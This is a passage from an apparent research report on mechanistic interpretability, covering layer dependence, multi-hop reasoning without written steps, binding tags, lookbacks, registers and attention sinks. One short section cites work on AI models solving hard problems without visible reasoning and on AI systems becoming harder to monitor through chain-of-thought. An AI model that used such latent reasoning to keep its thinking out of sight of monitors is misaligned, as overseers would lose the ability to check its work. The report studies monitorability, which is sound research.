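Most of these experiments use short texts, whereas agents work through many rounds of planning, tool use and feedback. Cui and Luo (2026) ran the layer-skipping test on agents doing research, writing code and processing tables in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping the middle and deep layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking had little effect on future tokens, as in Llama 3.1 70B. By the fourth turn, skipping layers between roughly 10 and 45 had a clear effect, and later layers depended more strongly on earlier ones.

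The detailed results come from a single coding task, though two other sets of tasks and a second model, Minimax-M2, showed the same change. Cui and Luo attribute the change to the growing complexity of the task. However, their measure takes the largest effect at any position, and later turns contain more text. If a large effect occurs at one position in 10,000, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of including one, while a text of 20,000 tokens has about an 86% chance. The reported effect could therefore grow even if the model used its layers the same way throughout. Comparing texts of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

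They also estimated where the models finish building their representations and where the prediction settles. In Qwen3, the layers switched from mostly erasing to mostly strengthening about 40% of the way through, but the logit lens didn't approach the final prediction until more than 90%. In GLM-4.5-Air, the switch came at 28% on research tasks and at 74% on code and tables, so its position can depend on the task as well as the model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied similar measures to Qwen 2.5 models and called for better-validated measures.

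### Composing early and refining late

The findings of Kim and Lim and of Csordás and colleagues mostly concern different parts of the network, so they conflict less than they seem to. The strongest interactions among four neighboring layers were early in six of Kim and Lim's seven models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers whose results later layers depended on were also in the first half. Both results fit the earlier finding that residual image networks build features in their first blocks and refine them afterward.

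The harm pruning does to performance on mathematics also fits this division. Late layers had little effect on future tokens but a large effect on the current one. In arithmetic, refining the current prediction may decide whether the next digit is right.

The evidence that late layers refine an estimate is stronger than the evidence that early layers run a program. Early layers clearly depend on each other, but they could be building a hierarchy of features, running a program or making large corrections to an estimate. Liu and colleagues argue that building new features from old ones is a poor description of most layers on most text. Their claim is compatible with a minority of layers, or of texts, requiring several steps in order.

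Amber-7B, Qwen 3 32B and ESM3 are exceptions to this division, and the architecture doesn't impose it. In the small transformers that Raj and Reddy trained on tree-shaped data, and in the models trained from scratch on arithmetic, later layers built on the results of earlier ones. Training on ordinary text may favor this less, because many tokens are easy to predict without a long calculation.

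## Where partial results appear in multi-step questions

Skipping layers can show which ones depend on each other, but not what they pass on. Questions that combine two facts make this easier to study, because researchers know in advance what the intermediate value should be. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model that works in steps has to identify Stevie Wonder before it can recall his mother, Lula Hardaway. Researchers call each fact a hop, and they call the entity that connects two hops, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. If $e_0$ is the song and $r_0$ and $r_1$ stand for "singer of" and "mother of", then

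$$e_1 = r_0(e_0), \qquad e_2 = r_1(e_1)$$

where $e_1$ is the bridge entity and $e_2$ is the answer.

In the program view, the bridge entity is a partial result. It appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model has to supply it. Two natural places to look for it are the last position of the song's title, where a model can work out the singer, and the last position of the prompt, where the model forms the answer from information that attention has brought over from the title.

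Training a probe to recognize thousands of names is impractical, so researchers mostly use the logit lens or a related tool, Patchscopes. Patchscopes copies a vector from one layer into a placeholder in another prompt, such as a list of names with short descriptions, and lets the model continue the text. If the continuation mentions Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity counts as readable at that layer. Patching can then test whether the model uses it. If it does, replacing the representation of Stevie Wonder with that of another singer halfway through the forward pass should make the model name that singer's mother.

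### When the first hop comes too late

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that Llama 2 models in that test reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to use it for the second hop.

*Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 paper by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, offered an explanation. In their experiments, early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to find the answer. The timing matters because each layer runs only once. Suppose a 32-layer model looks up people's mothers in layers 10 to 20. Those layers can use the singer's name if the model has identified him by layer 8, but not if it identifies him only at layer 22, because they have already run.

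To test this, Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the remaining layers again, a method they call back-patching. This gives the layers that store the second fact another chance to use the bridge entity. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that back-patching corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The result fits the explanation, but running some layers twice also adds computation, which might help for other reasons.

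*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a clearer answer to the Dallas question from earlier in the report. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They split the activations into features and traced how these influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate result rather than merely representing it. The researchers also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so two routes can contribute to the same answer.

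### Answers that skip the bridge

Such direct paths are a problem for any test based only on answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find the year, 1984, and then the host. It could also answer "United States" because her name and that country often occur together in its training text, or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

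Pan and colleagues cite a study in which removing shortcuts of this kind cut performance by nearly a factor of three. In the same study, the bridge entity was readable when the model reasoned in steps but not when it took a shortcut. So when a search fails to find the bridge entity, the model may have answered without it.

Testing models on invented facts rules out memorized links more thoroughly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. For example, a model might be trained on the fact that a fictional person lives in Lyon, then asked to name that person's country. No earlier text links the person to France, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model combined the new fact with stored information about Lyon.

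The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed to combine two invented facts. The successes show that composition occurs within a forward pass. The failures may reflect the effects of fine-tuning more than a general limit on composition, because fine-tuning may store facts in a form, or at a depth, that makes them hard to combine.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

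If a model works through the hops in order, the bridge entity should become readable before any answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, using Llama 3 8B and an older open model, GPT-J-6B. They kept only questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each separate fact, and recorded the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could read each entity.

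They mainly compare the first bridge entity at the position of the subject (the song title in the example) with the final answer at the last position. The table gives the results for Llama 3. Its last column covers only questions where both entities were readable (258 with two hops, 185 with three and 116 with four).

| Hops | First bridge entity readable (average layer) | Final answer readable (average layer) | Questions where the answer was readable first |
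|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer for every number of hops in GPT-J, and for all but four-hop questions in Llama 3. Individual questions varied a lot, and the answer appeared first in more than a third of Llama 3's two-hop questions. The answer became readable in earlier layers as chains grew longer, which fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the depth score didn't rise with the number of facts.

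Liu and colleagues argue that early layers bring up many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They describe the result as a mixture of routes. Leaving out the less important ones, the probability of the right answer after $n$ hops is

$$P(e_n) \approx P(\text{steps}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}) + P(\text{direct})\, P(e_n \mid \text{direct})$$

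Suppose a model answers step by step 70% of the time, with a 90% chance of success at each hop, and recalls the answer directly 30% of the time, with a 40% chance of success regardless of the number of hops. With two hops, it is right 69% of the time, and direct recall produces 17% of the correct answers. With four hops, it is right 58% of the time, and direct recall produces 21%. Direct recall can therefore account for a larger share of correct answers on longer chains, even if the model uses it no more often.

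However, some of the early readings may be accidental. The researchers acknowledge that vectors from the first few layers can lead Patchscopes to produce random text, which often contains common countries and cities. If each reading has a 5% chance of naming the right country by luck, the chance of at least one hit in the first four layers is 19%, or 46% if the experimenter repeats each reading three times and counts any hit. If more of the four-hop questions end in a common place name, luck could produce the same trend.

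Liu and colleagues tried to filter out unrelated text. Llama 3's reversal on four-hop questions remained, but one filter reduced the gap between the averages from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

They also tested whether the early information affects the answer. They ran each question with a corrupted subject and copied the resulting activations, one layer and position at a time, into a normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few positions lowered the probability of the right answer more than corrupting the subject's position did. In Llama 3, corrupting those layers had a much weaker effect than corrupting the subject's position. So the early information seems to matter less in Llama 3, where the answer was readable unusually early.

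These results are evidence against a strict sequence in which a model always finishes one hop before starting the next. But the bridge entity still came first in most two-hop cases, and the Texas experiment shows a model using a bridge entity, so the results don't show that models skip the steps on most questions.

### A chain of numbers in one forward pass

Arithmetic is a cleaner test, because a model can't have memorized the answers to problems with random numbers. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, a large open model, problems such as "If $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$, what is $3da - 79$?" The model had to answer immediately. The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164.

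DeepSeek V3 got 31% of these problems right. Across 500 examples, the logit lens showed the chain's earlier values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, all at the position where the answer forms. This is close to what the program view predicts. The order comes from results combined across examples, so it may not hold for every problem.

Accuracy rose to 61% when the researchers inserted filler, such as rows of dots or numbers counting upward, between the question and the answer. Filler adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. It gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, and attention makes the results available to later positions. With filler, the same values appeared in the same order by depth, but were spread over the filler positions.

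The researchers then paired problems that had the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the keys and values stored at the filler positions from the first problem's run into the second's. Among the second run's candidate answers, the first problem's answer had a typical rank of 236 before the copy and 15 after it. The copy changed the output in 35% of cases but produced exactly the first problem's answer in only 6%. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, but they are probably not its only source.

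In a related task, the model computes sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, or 74 + 6. When the model answered correctly, both numbers were readable, and their sum appeared in the last layers. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not. Recall had therefore succeeded and the addition had failed, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

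### How many hops models manage

A question that needs only two simple steps can still be too hard for a fairly large model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then matched three more people to them, for example by stating that Bob and Ann were born in the same year. The model had to complete the sentence "Bob was born in the year of".

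Guessing among the three years gives 33%. Without unrelated text in the prompt, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of that. Those transformers reached about 50%, the expected score from solving a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

All the models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the birth year directly and included no unrelated text, so they could easily find a single fact. The architecture is also deep enough for the task, since two attention steps in different layers could look up Ann and then her year. Ordinary pretraining at this scale didn't teach the models to combine the two lookups reliably.

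Larger models do better on multi-step questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions about well-known facts. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text and reads back. A two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the $n$th US state to join the union, where $n$ is the age at which Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod.

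To make shortcuts less useful, Greenblatt combined unrelated facts and chose question types with many possible answers. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. These tests used the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

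GPT-4 got at most 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini results are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning remained.

Chaining facts is harder than recalling several at once. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, which a model can look up in parallel, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right. These questions weren't identical to the chained ones, but the difference in accuracy suggests that much of the difficulty lies in using one result to find the next. Recall is also part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the two-hop and three-hop problems and more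 than 75% of the four-hop ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its latest tests on December 2, 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). According to the Chinese news site Ifeng Tech in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model tested before it managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

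These times are estimates of difficulty and don't convert into a number of hops, because a student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an approach that the model recalls at once. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to better next-token prediction in pretraining and to some changes in architecture, so more layers are not the only possible explanation for the improvement.

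### Learning the steps from the final answer alone

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, studied a task that needs no stored facts. The model receives a shuffled list of links that form a star, with several branches of equal length extending from a center. It also receives the far end of one branch and must name the point on that branch next to the center. If the center is S, the branches are S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F, and the target is F, the answer is D. Nothing near the center distinguishes the branches, so the natural method is to trace back from F to E to D. The researchers count a branch of three points, such as D–E–F, as three steps.

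They trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the final answer. GPT-5.4 wasn't available for training, so they showed it solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the most steps each model managed this way.

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | 5 |
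| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

A model counts as managing a length if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches, which is a generous standard. At five steps, Qwen 3 32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten. Two branches should be easier than five, so whether the model learned the method in training seems to have depended partly on luck.

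Other results also suggest that the limit comes from training rather than from the number of layers. Increasing the small transformer from 8 layers to 16 or 32 didn't help. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. The layers can evidently carry out more steps than the model can learn from scratch.

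The likely reason is that training doesn't reward partial progress. A model that correctly traces three of six steps still can't identify which branch leads to the target, so its answer is no better than a guess. A curriculum that includes short branches removes this obstacle, because a model that can trace three steps has to learn only one more to solve a four-step problem. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained this way reached at least 15 steps in one forward pass. When models could write out the path, they learned to solve 20-step problems in 20 training updates.

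The step counts could also overstate the amount of sequential computation, since a network could join neighboring links in parallel, as it can with the cup moves. The models' behavior suggests that they trace the path instead. The small transformer's attention concentrated on the correct branch when there were at least three branches. When fine-tuned language models failed on longer branches, many of their wrong answers were points further along the correct branch, as if the models had worked back from the target and stopped too soon.

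### What models store when they track permutations

Tracking shuffled cups is another task with known intermediate values, but a model can combine moves in parallel without storing the arrangement after each one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that some trained models use this parallel method, while others also use parity. Parity is whether an arrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach, and knowing it rules out half of the possible arrangements.

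Some models never learn to track more than parity over long sequences. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers to give the arrangement after every move in sequences of 100 random moves. With four cups, which have 24 possible arrangements, a four-layer model could reliably track the exact arrangement for only nine moves after five million training updates. Beyond 16 moves, it was right about 8% of the time, twice the chance rate.

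The model had kept the parity, which it got right 99.7% of the time. Knowing the parity leaves 12 possible arrangements, so guessing among them is right 8.3% of the time. For five cups, parity leaves 60 of 120 arrangements, and the models' accuracy on later moves was again close to the predicted 1.67%.

Parity is easier to compute than the arrangement because it doesn't depend on the order of the moves. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from doing the same swaps in reverse order, but both arrangements are even. A model can therefore find the parity by counting how many moves are odd. Beyond the point where the models could track the arrangement exactly, shuffling the earlier moves barely changed their predictions, as expected.

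Zhang and Li also proved how well any model that ignores order can do. Let $C_t$ be its best possible accuracy after $t$ random moves, and let $f$ be the number of arrangements that it can't tell apart in the long run. Then

$$\frac{1}{f} \le C_t \le \frac{1}{f} + \frac{f-1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}}$$

For four cups, $f$ is 12. After 17 moves, the last term is 0.008, so knowing which moves occurred, but not their order, can raise accuracy from 8.3% to at most 9.1%.

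Low accuracy could also mean that the activations contain the exact arrangement but the output step fails to use it. Zhang and Li checked this with linear probes in a model that tracked only the 12 even arrangements of four cups. These fall into three classes of four, and a model can identify the class without knowing the order of the moves. The model predicted the right class 99.96% of the time and the right arrangement 24.98% of the time. Probes could decode the class from its activations but were near chance at identifying the correct arrangement within the class. Linear probes could miss a nonlinear encoding of the arrangement, but the model's predictions were spread almost evenly over the four members of the class, so it made no visible use of such an encoding.

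Recurrent networks learned finer distinctions, and some eventually tracked all 120 arrangements of five cups exactly. Zhang and Li found that in a version with only the 60 even arrangements, a network at one stage sorted them into 20 groups of three. A few directions in its state encoded the group. When Zhang and Li swapped the state's components along those directions between two runs, then gave both runs the same further moves, each run's predictions followed the group it had received from the other.

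## Whether layers store counters, pointers and other state

Bridge entities, sums and cup arrangements all follow from the question, so they could count as features of the input under the hierarchy view. The program view more distinctively predicts that some activations hold state information, which organizes the processing, like the counters and pointers in the textbook's comparison with software.

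Whether trained networks store state information, such as counters and pointers, depends on how strictly the term is defined. Under a strict definition, state information must not depend on the input's content. A network computes every activation from its input and its fixed weights, so if an activation at the same layer and position differs between two inputs, it carries information about them. Only values that are the same for every input qualify, such as a constant or the number of a position. Under a looser definition, state information may depend on the input if the network uses it to run the procedure. The program counter in the constructed looped model is state only under the looser definition.

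The two readings call for different experiments. To test the strict one, an experimenter can replace an activation with its average over many inputs. If the network works as well as before, but fails when the activation is set to zero, it depends on the activation's average value but not on how the activation varies between inputs. Testing the loose reading requires patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another. If the activation means "read the second item", copying it into a run on a different list should make the network return the second item of the new list. If it held the item itself, the network would return the item from the old list.

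### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of limited width, so a language model has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum". Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to add up their lengths.

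Several attention heads in the first layer produce a rough count of the characters in the current line. Each attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different distances, so their combined outputs indicate roughly how many tokens the line contains. They count each token as about four characters, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. The five main heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%, so the second layer improves the first layer's estimate, as the refinement view would predict.

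A linear probe can read the count from the model's activations almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, almost entirely within six dimensions, rather than a straight line. A straight line would require either very large values or very small gaps between neighboring counts.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version, the count $i$ is a point on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and the width $w$ is a point at $2w$ degrees. An attention head scores them by their dot product. If its query matrix first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the score is

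$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(i + 5 - w)\big)$$

The score peaks at a count of 45 for a width of 50, and at a count of 75 for a width of 80. The head therefore responds five characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. If the count and width were plain numbers, their product would keep rising as the count increased.

Haiku has heads that work much like this. They align each character count with a slightly larger line width, and attend strongly to the previous line break when the two match. One head can't measure the space left on the line by itself. In the simplified version, it gives the same score with two characters left as with eight. Haiku combines heads with different offsets, and later layers compare the space left with the length of the next word.

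Interventions show that the model uses the count. Removing the count's dimensions from one early layer substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also made the model miscount by inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Some counting heads attended to these symbols as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next one, although the line was as long as before.

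The exact shape of the curve may matter less. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined a similar curve in another model and reported an average error of 7.3 characters after training the model to match an idealized helix, compared with 4.6 after training on line breaks directly.

The character count is state information only on the loose reading. A defender of the hierarchy view can claim it as a feature, because it is a fact about the text that the model builds from simpler facts, the lengths of tokens. In the receipt example, it resembles the running total more than the finger, because it is a count of characters rather than of the model's own steps. An ordinary transformer probably has little use for a step counter, since each layer runs once and has its own weights.

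### Tags that link names to facts

The evidence for pointers is stronger. Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach a matching tag, or binding ID, to each name and its country. If $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ is the tag of the $k$th pair, the activations at the country amount to

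$$f(a) + b(k)$$

When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. Swapping the tags on France and Thailand should therefore make the model answer that Bob lives in Paris. To swap them, Feng and Steinhardt estimated $b(2) - b(1)$ by averaging over many texts, then added it at France and subtracted it at Thailand. They also swapped the tags on the names. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the original answer.

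| Tags swapped on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

In the last row, making both swaps caused the tags to match again, and the answers recovered. If the swaps had simply damaged the activations, making both should have been worse than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

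The tags don't depend on which names or countries appear, and they partly carry over between tasks. With three pairs, the model answered 71% of the questions about capitals correctly using tags estimated from a task about colored shapes. It got 88% right with tags from the capitals task itself and about 31%, close to chance, with random tags.

Still, the tags don't quite meet the strict reading, because they depend on the order in which the pairs appear. On the hierarchy view, Bob's tag could describe him as the second person in the text. But when Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a smaller LLaMA model with mixtures of tags, some with negative weights, the model still matched names to countries as long as the tags were far enough apart. These mixtures don't correspond to any position in the text's order, so the tags seem to work as addresses, which only have to match between a name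 and its country. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task for which a model used a different mechanism, so this one isn't universal.

### Following a pointer to a third answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model follows such a pointer through its layers. They gave short stories to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her container.

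They describe two steps, which they call lookbacks. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second, and copies the marks of the character and container to the position of the drink, where they serve as an address. The question about Carla and her container produces matching marks at the last position, which serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information that the answer is the second drink. In the next step, "second drink" serves as the pointer, and attention uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

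To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story in which Carla acts first and fills her container with tea. They then copied the activations at the last position, one layer at a time, into the run on the original story.

| Layer copied | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Coffee |
| Any from 34 to 52 | Beer |
| Any after 56 | Tea |

The answer "beer" is wrong for both stories, but it makes sense if the copied activations mean "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, the model has already retrieved the word, so the copied activations carry "tea". This pattern was consistent across 80 story pairs.

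Some stories also state whether Carla can see what Bob does. The researchers tried to change the answer from "unknown" to Bob's drink by copying activations from a story in which she can see him. Copying them at the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying them at the question worked after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both. This would be expected if the sentence holds an address and the question holds a pointer, because changing only one leaves them mismatched.

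These experiments are strong causal evidence for pointers on the loose reading, at least in short two-character stories that the model understands correctly. The model computes "second drink" to find the answer two dozen layers before the end. One can still call "second drink" a feature of the story, but that does little to explain why the model computes it.

Pointers based on order work less well in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that these pointers are reliable near the beginning and end of a list but imprecise in the middle. The models therefore combine them with two other mechanisms, one that uses the words paired with the answer and one that points to the answer directly. Because the models use paired words to find the answer, they don't keep addresses and content entirely separate.

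### Background patches as working space

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and treats each as a token, whose activations one would expect to describe that patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patches in Meta's largest DINOv2 model have activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appear around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform background areas such as sky. Linear probes on single patches gave different results for outlier and ordinary patches.

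| What the probe predicts | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Class of the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Outliers therefore contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process global information. When they trained models with a few extra blank tokens, which they call registers, the outliers disappeared from the image patches.

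This supports the idea that activations serve as memory, but not yet the idea that they store state information. The type of aircraft describes the input, and under the hierarchy view, late layers should represent it, so only where the model stores it is surprising.

The effect also depends on the architecture. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed it in standard vision transformers, including OpenCLIP, where outliers predicted the image class with 69% accuracy and ordinary patches with 59%. In PVT, which lowers the resolution from stage to stage, outliers predicted it less accurately than ordinary patches.

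Probes show only what the outliers contain. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) intervened on OpenCLIP to find out what the outliers do. They found about ten MLP units that create the outliers, and could move the outliers to any patch by changing where these units were active. In a related model, they moved outliers onto misleading words written on objects. The words then caused misclassifications 7.5% of the time instead of 50.5%, so becoming an outlier does erase what a patch contains.

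Switching the units off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues then gave each attention head one extra place to attend to, with a fixed key $k'$ and value $v'$:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \ k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v' \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of the ordinary tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key. The fixed vectors were averages over 1,000 images, so they contained nothing specific to the image being processed. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. So for this task, the model's accuracy depends on the outliers but not on the information about the image that probes can detect in them. This meets the strict reading, and the evidence is causal.

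Registers in other models may do more. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, studied a small DINOv2 model trained with four registers. Replacing one register with its average hardly changed the model's final activations, but replacing two changed them drastically. If the registers were constants, their averages should have been adequate substitutes. The result comes from one layer of one model.

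### Constants that absorb attention

Similarly, many attention heads in language models give most of their attention to the first token, even when it has nothing to do with the text that follows. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It usually also has a few massive activations, which can be thousands of times larger than typical ones.

A common explanation is that a head's attention proportions must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to attend to something. Suppose nine ordinary tokens each score 0 and the first token scores 6. The first token then gets 98% of the attention, because $e^6/(e^6 + 9) \approx 0.98$. If its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream. If one of the ordinary tokens becomes relevant and scores 9, it gets 95% of the attention, and the head's output comes mostly from that token.

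Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, tested whether variation in the massive activations matters. LLaMA2-7B has at most four, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest is around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. In the layer where the massive activations first appear, the researchers set them either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts.

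| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

This is the clearest case of state information on the strict reading. The models depend heavily on a few activations, but not on how those activations vary between texts.

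Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the values arise and why they make the whole vector nearly constant. An early MLP contains a few outputs that behave roughly like

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the rescaled input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda$ is very large. A token whose vector points along $s$ therefore gets enormous values. Before the next layer reads the vector, it rescales it to a standard length. Take two vectors, (2000, 3) and (2000, −5). Rescaled to length 1, they become about (1, 0.0015) and (1, −0.0025), so the difference between them almost vanishes. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in layer 2 creates the massive values, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them by adding their negatives. This is a clear example of the memory management that Elhage and colleagues suspected.

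Researchers disagree about how much models need sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changes to a model's design can remove either the sinks or the massive activations without making its predictions worse. They argue that sinks help heads focus on nearby words and that the two coincide mainly because of where transformers rescale their vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes the sinks to the massive activations. It found that completely removing sinks hurt performance, while moderately weakening them improved it. In the three models that *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examined, massive activations appeared before the sinks or in the same layer, but their causal role depended on the architecture. These findings are compatible if models can learn to do without sinks but come to rely on them when training produces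 them.

The massive activations are constant, so they are hardly counters or pointers. They cannot record how far a computation has got, and work more like extra weights stored among the activations. In support of this, when Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with explicit fixed keys and values in attention, like those that Jiang and colleagues added to OpenCLIP, the massive activations never formed. A defender of the hierarchy view might instead object that the massive activations mark the first token, which is a fact about the text, but this objection is weaker because it doesn't explain why the model fails without them.

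### What probes leave out

A researcher has to decide what to look for before training a probe, and the candidates are usually properties of the input, such as its topic, grammar or objects. A layer can contain much else, so a failed probe doesn't show that the layer does nothing.

In the drink stories, for example, the last position holds a pointer to the first or second drink between layers 34 and 52. If each drink appears equally often in either place, a probe for "coffee" should do no better than chance there, even though the model has already determined which drink to name. A probe for "first or second" should succeed, but a researcher would train one only if they suspected a pointer.

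Successful probes can mislead too. If Carla always came second in the training stories, a probe could seem to detect her name when it was actually detecting her place in the order. Varying the order would show which one it detects.

Constants are even harder to find with a probe, because a probe learns from differences between inputs and can't learn anything from an activation that never changes. Jiang and colleagues point out that correlating the outlier-producing units with features of the image wouldn't reveal what those units do.

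Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and they made little progress. They had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the position in the line and the line width, and hadn't expected the width to appear only at line breaks. They found the right quantities after splitting the activations into features without choosing labels in advance.

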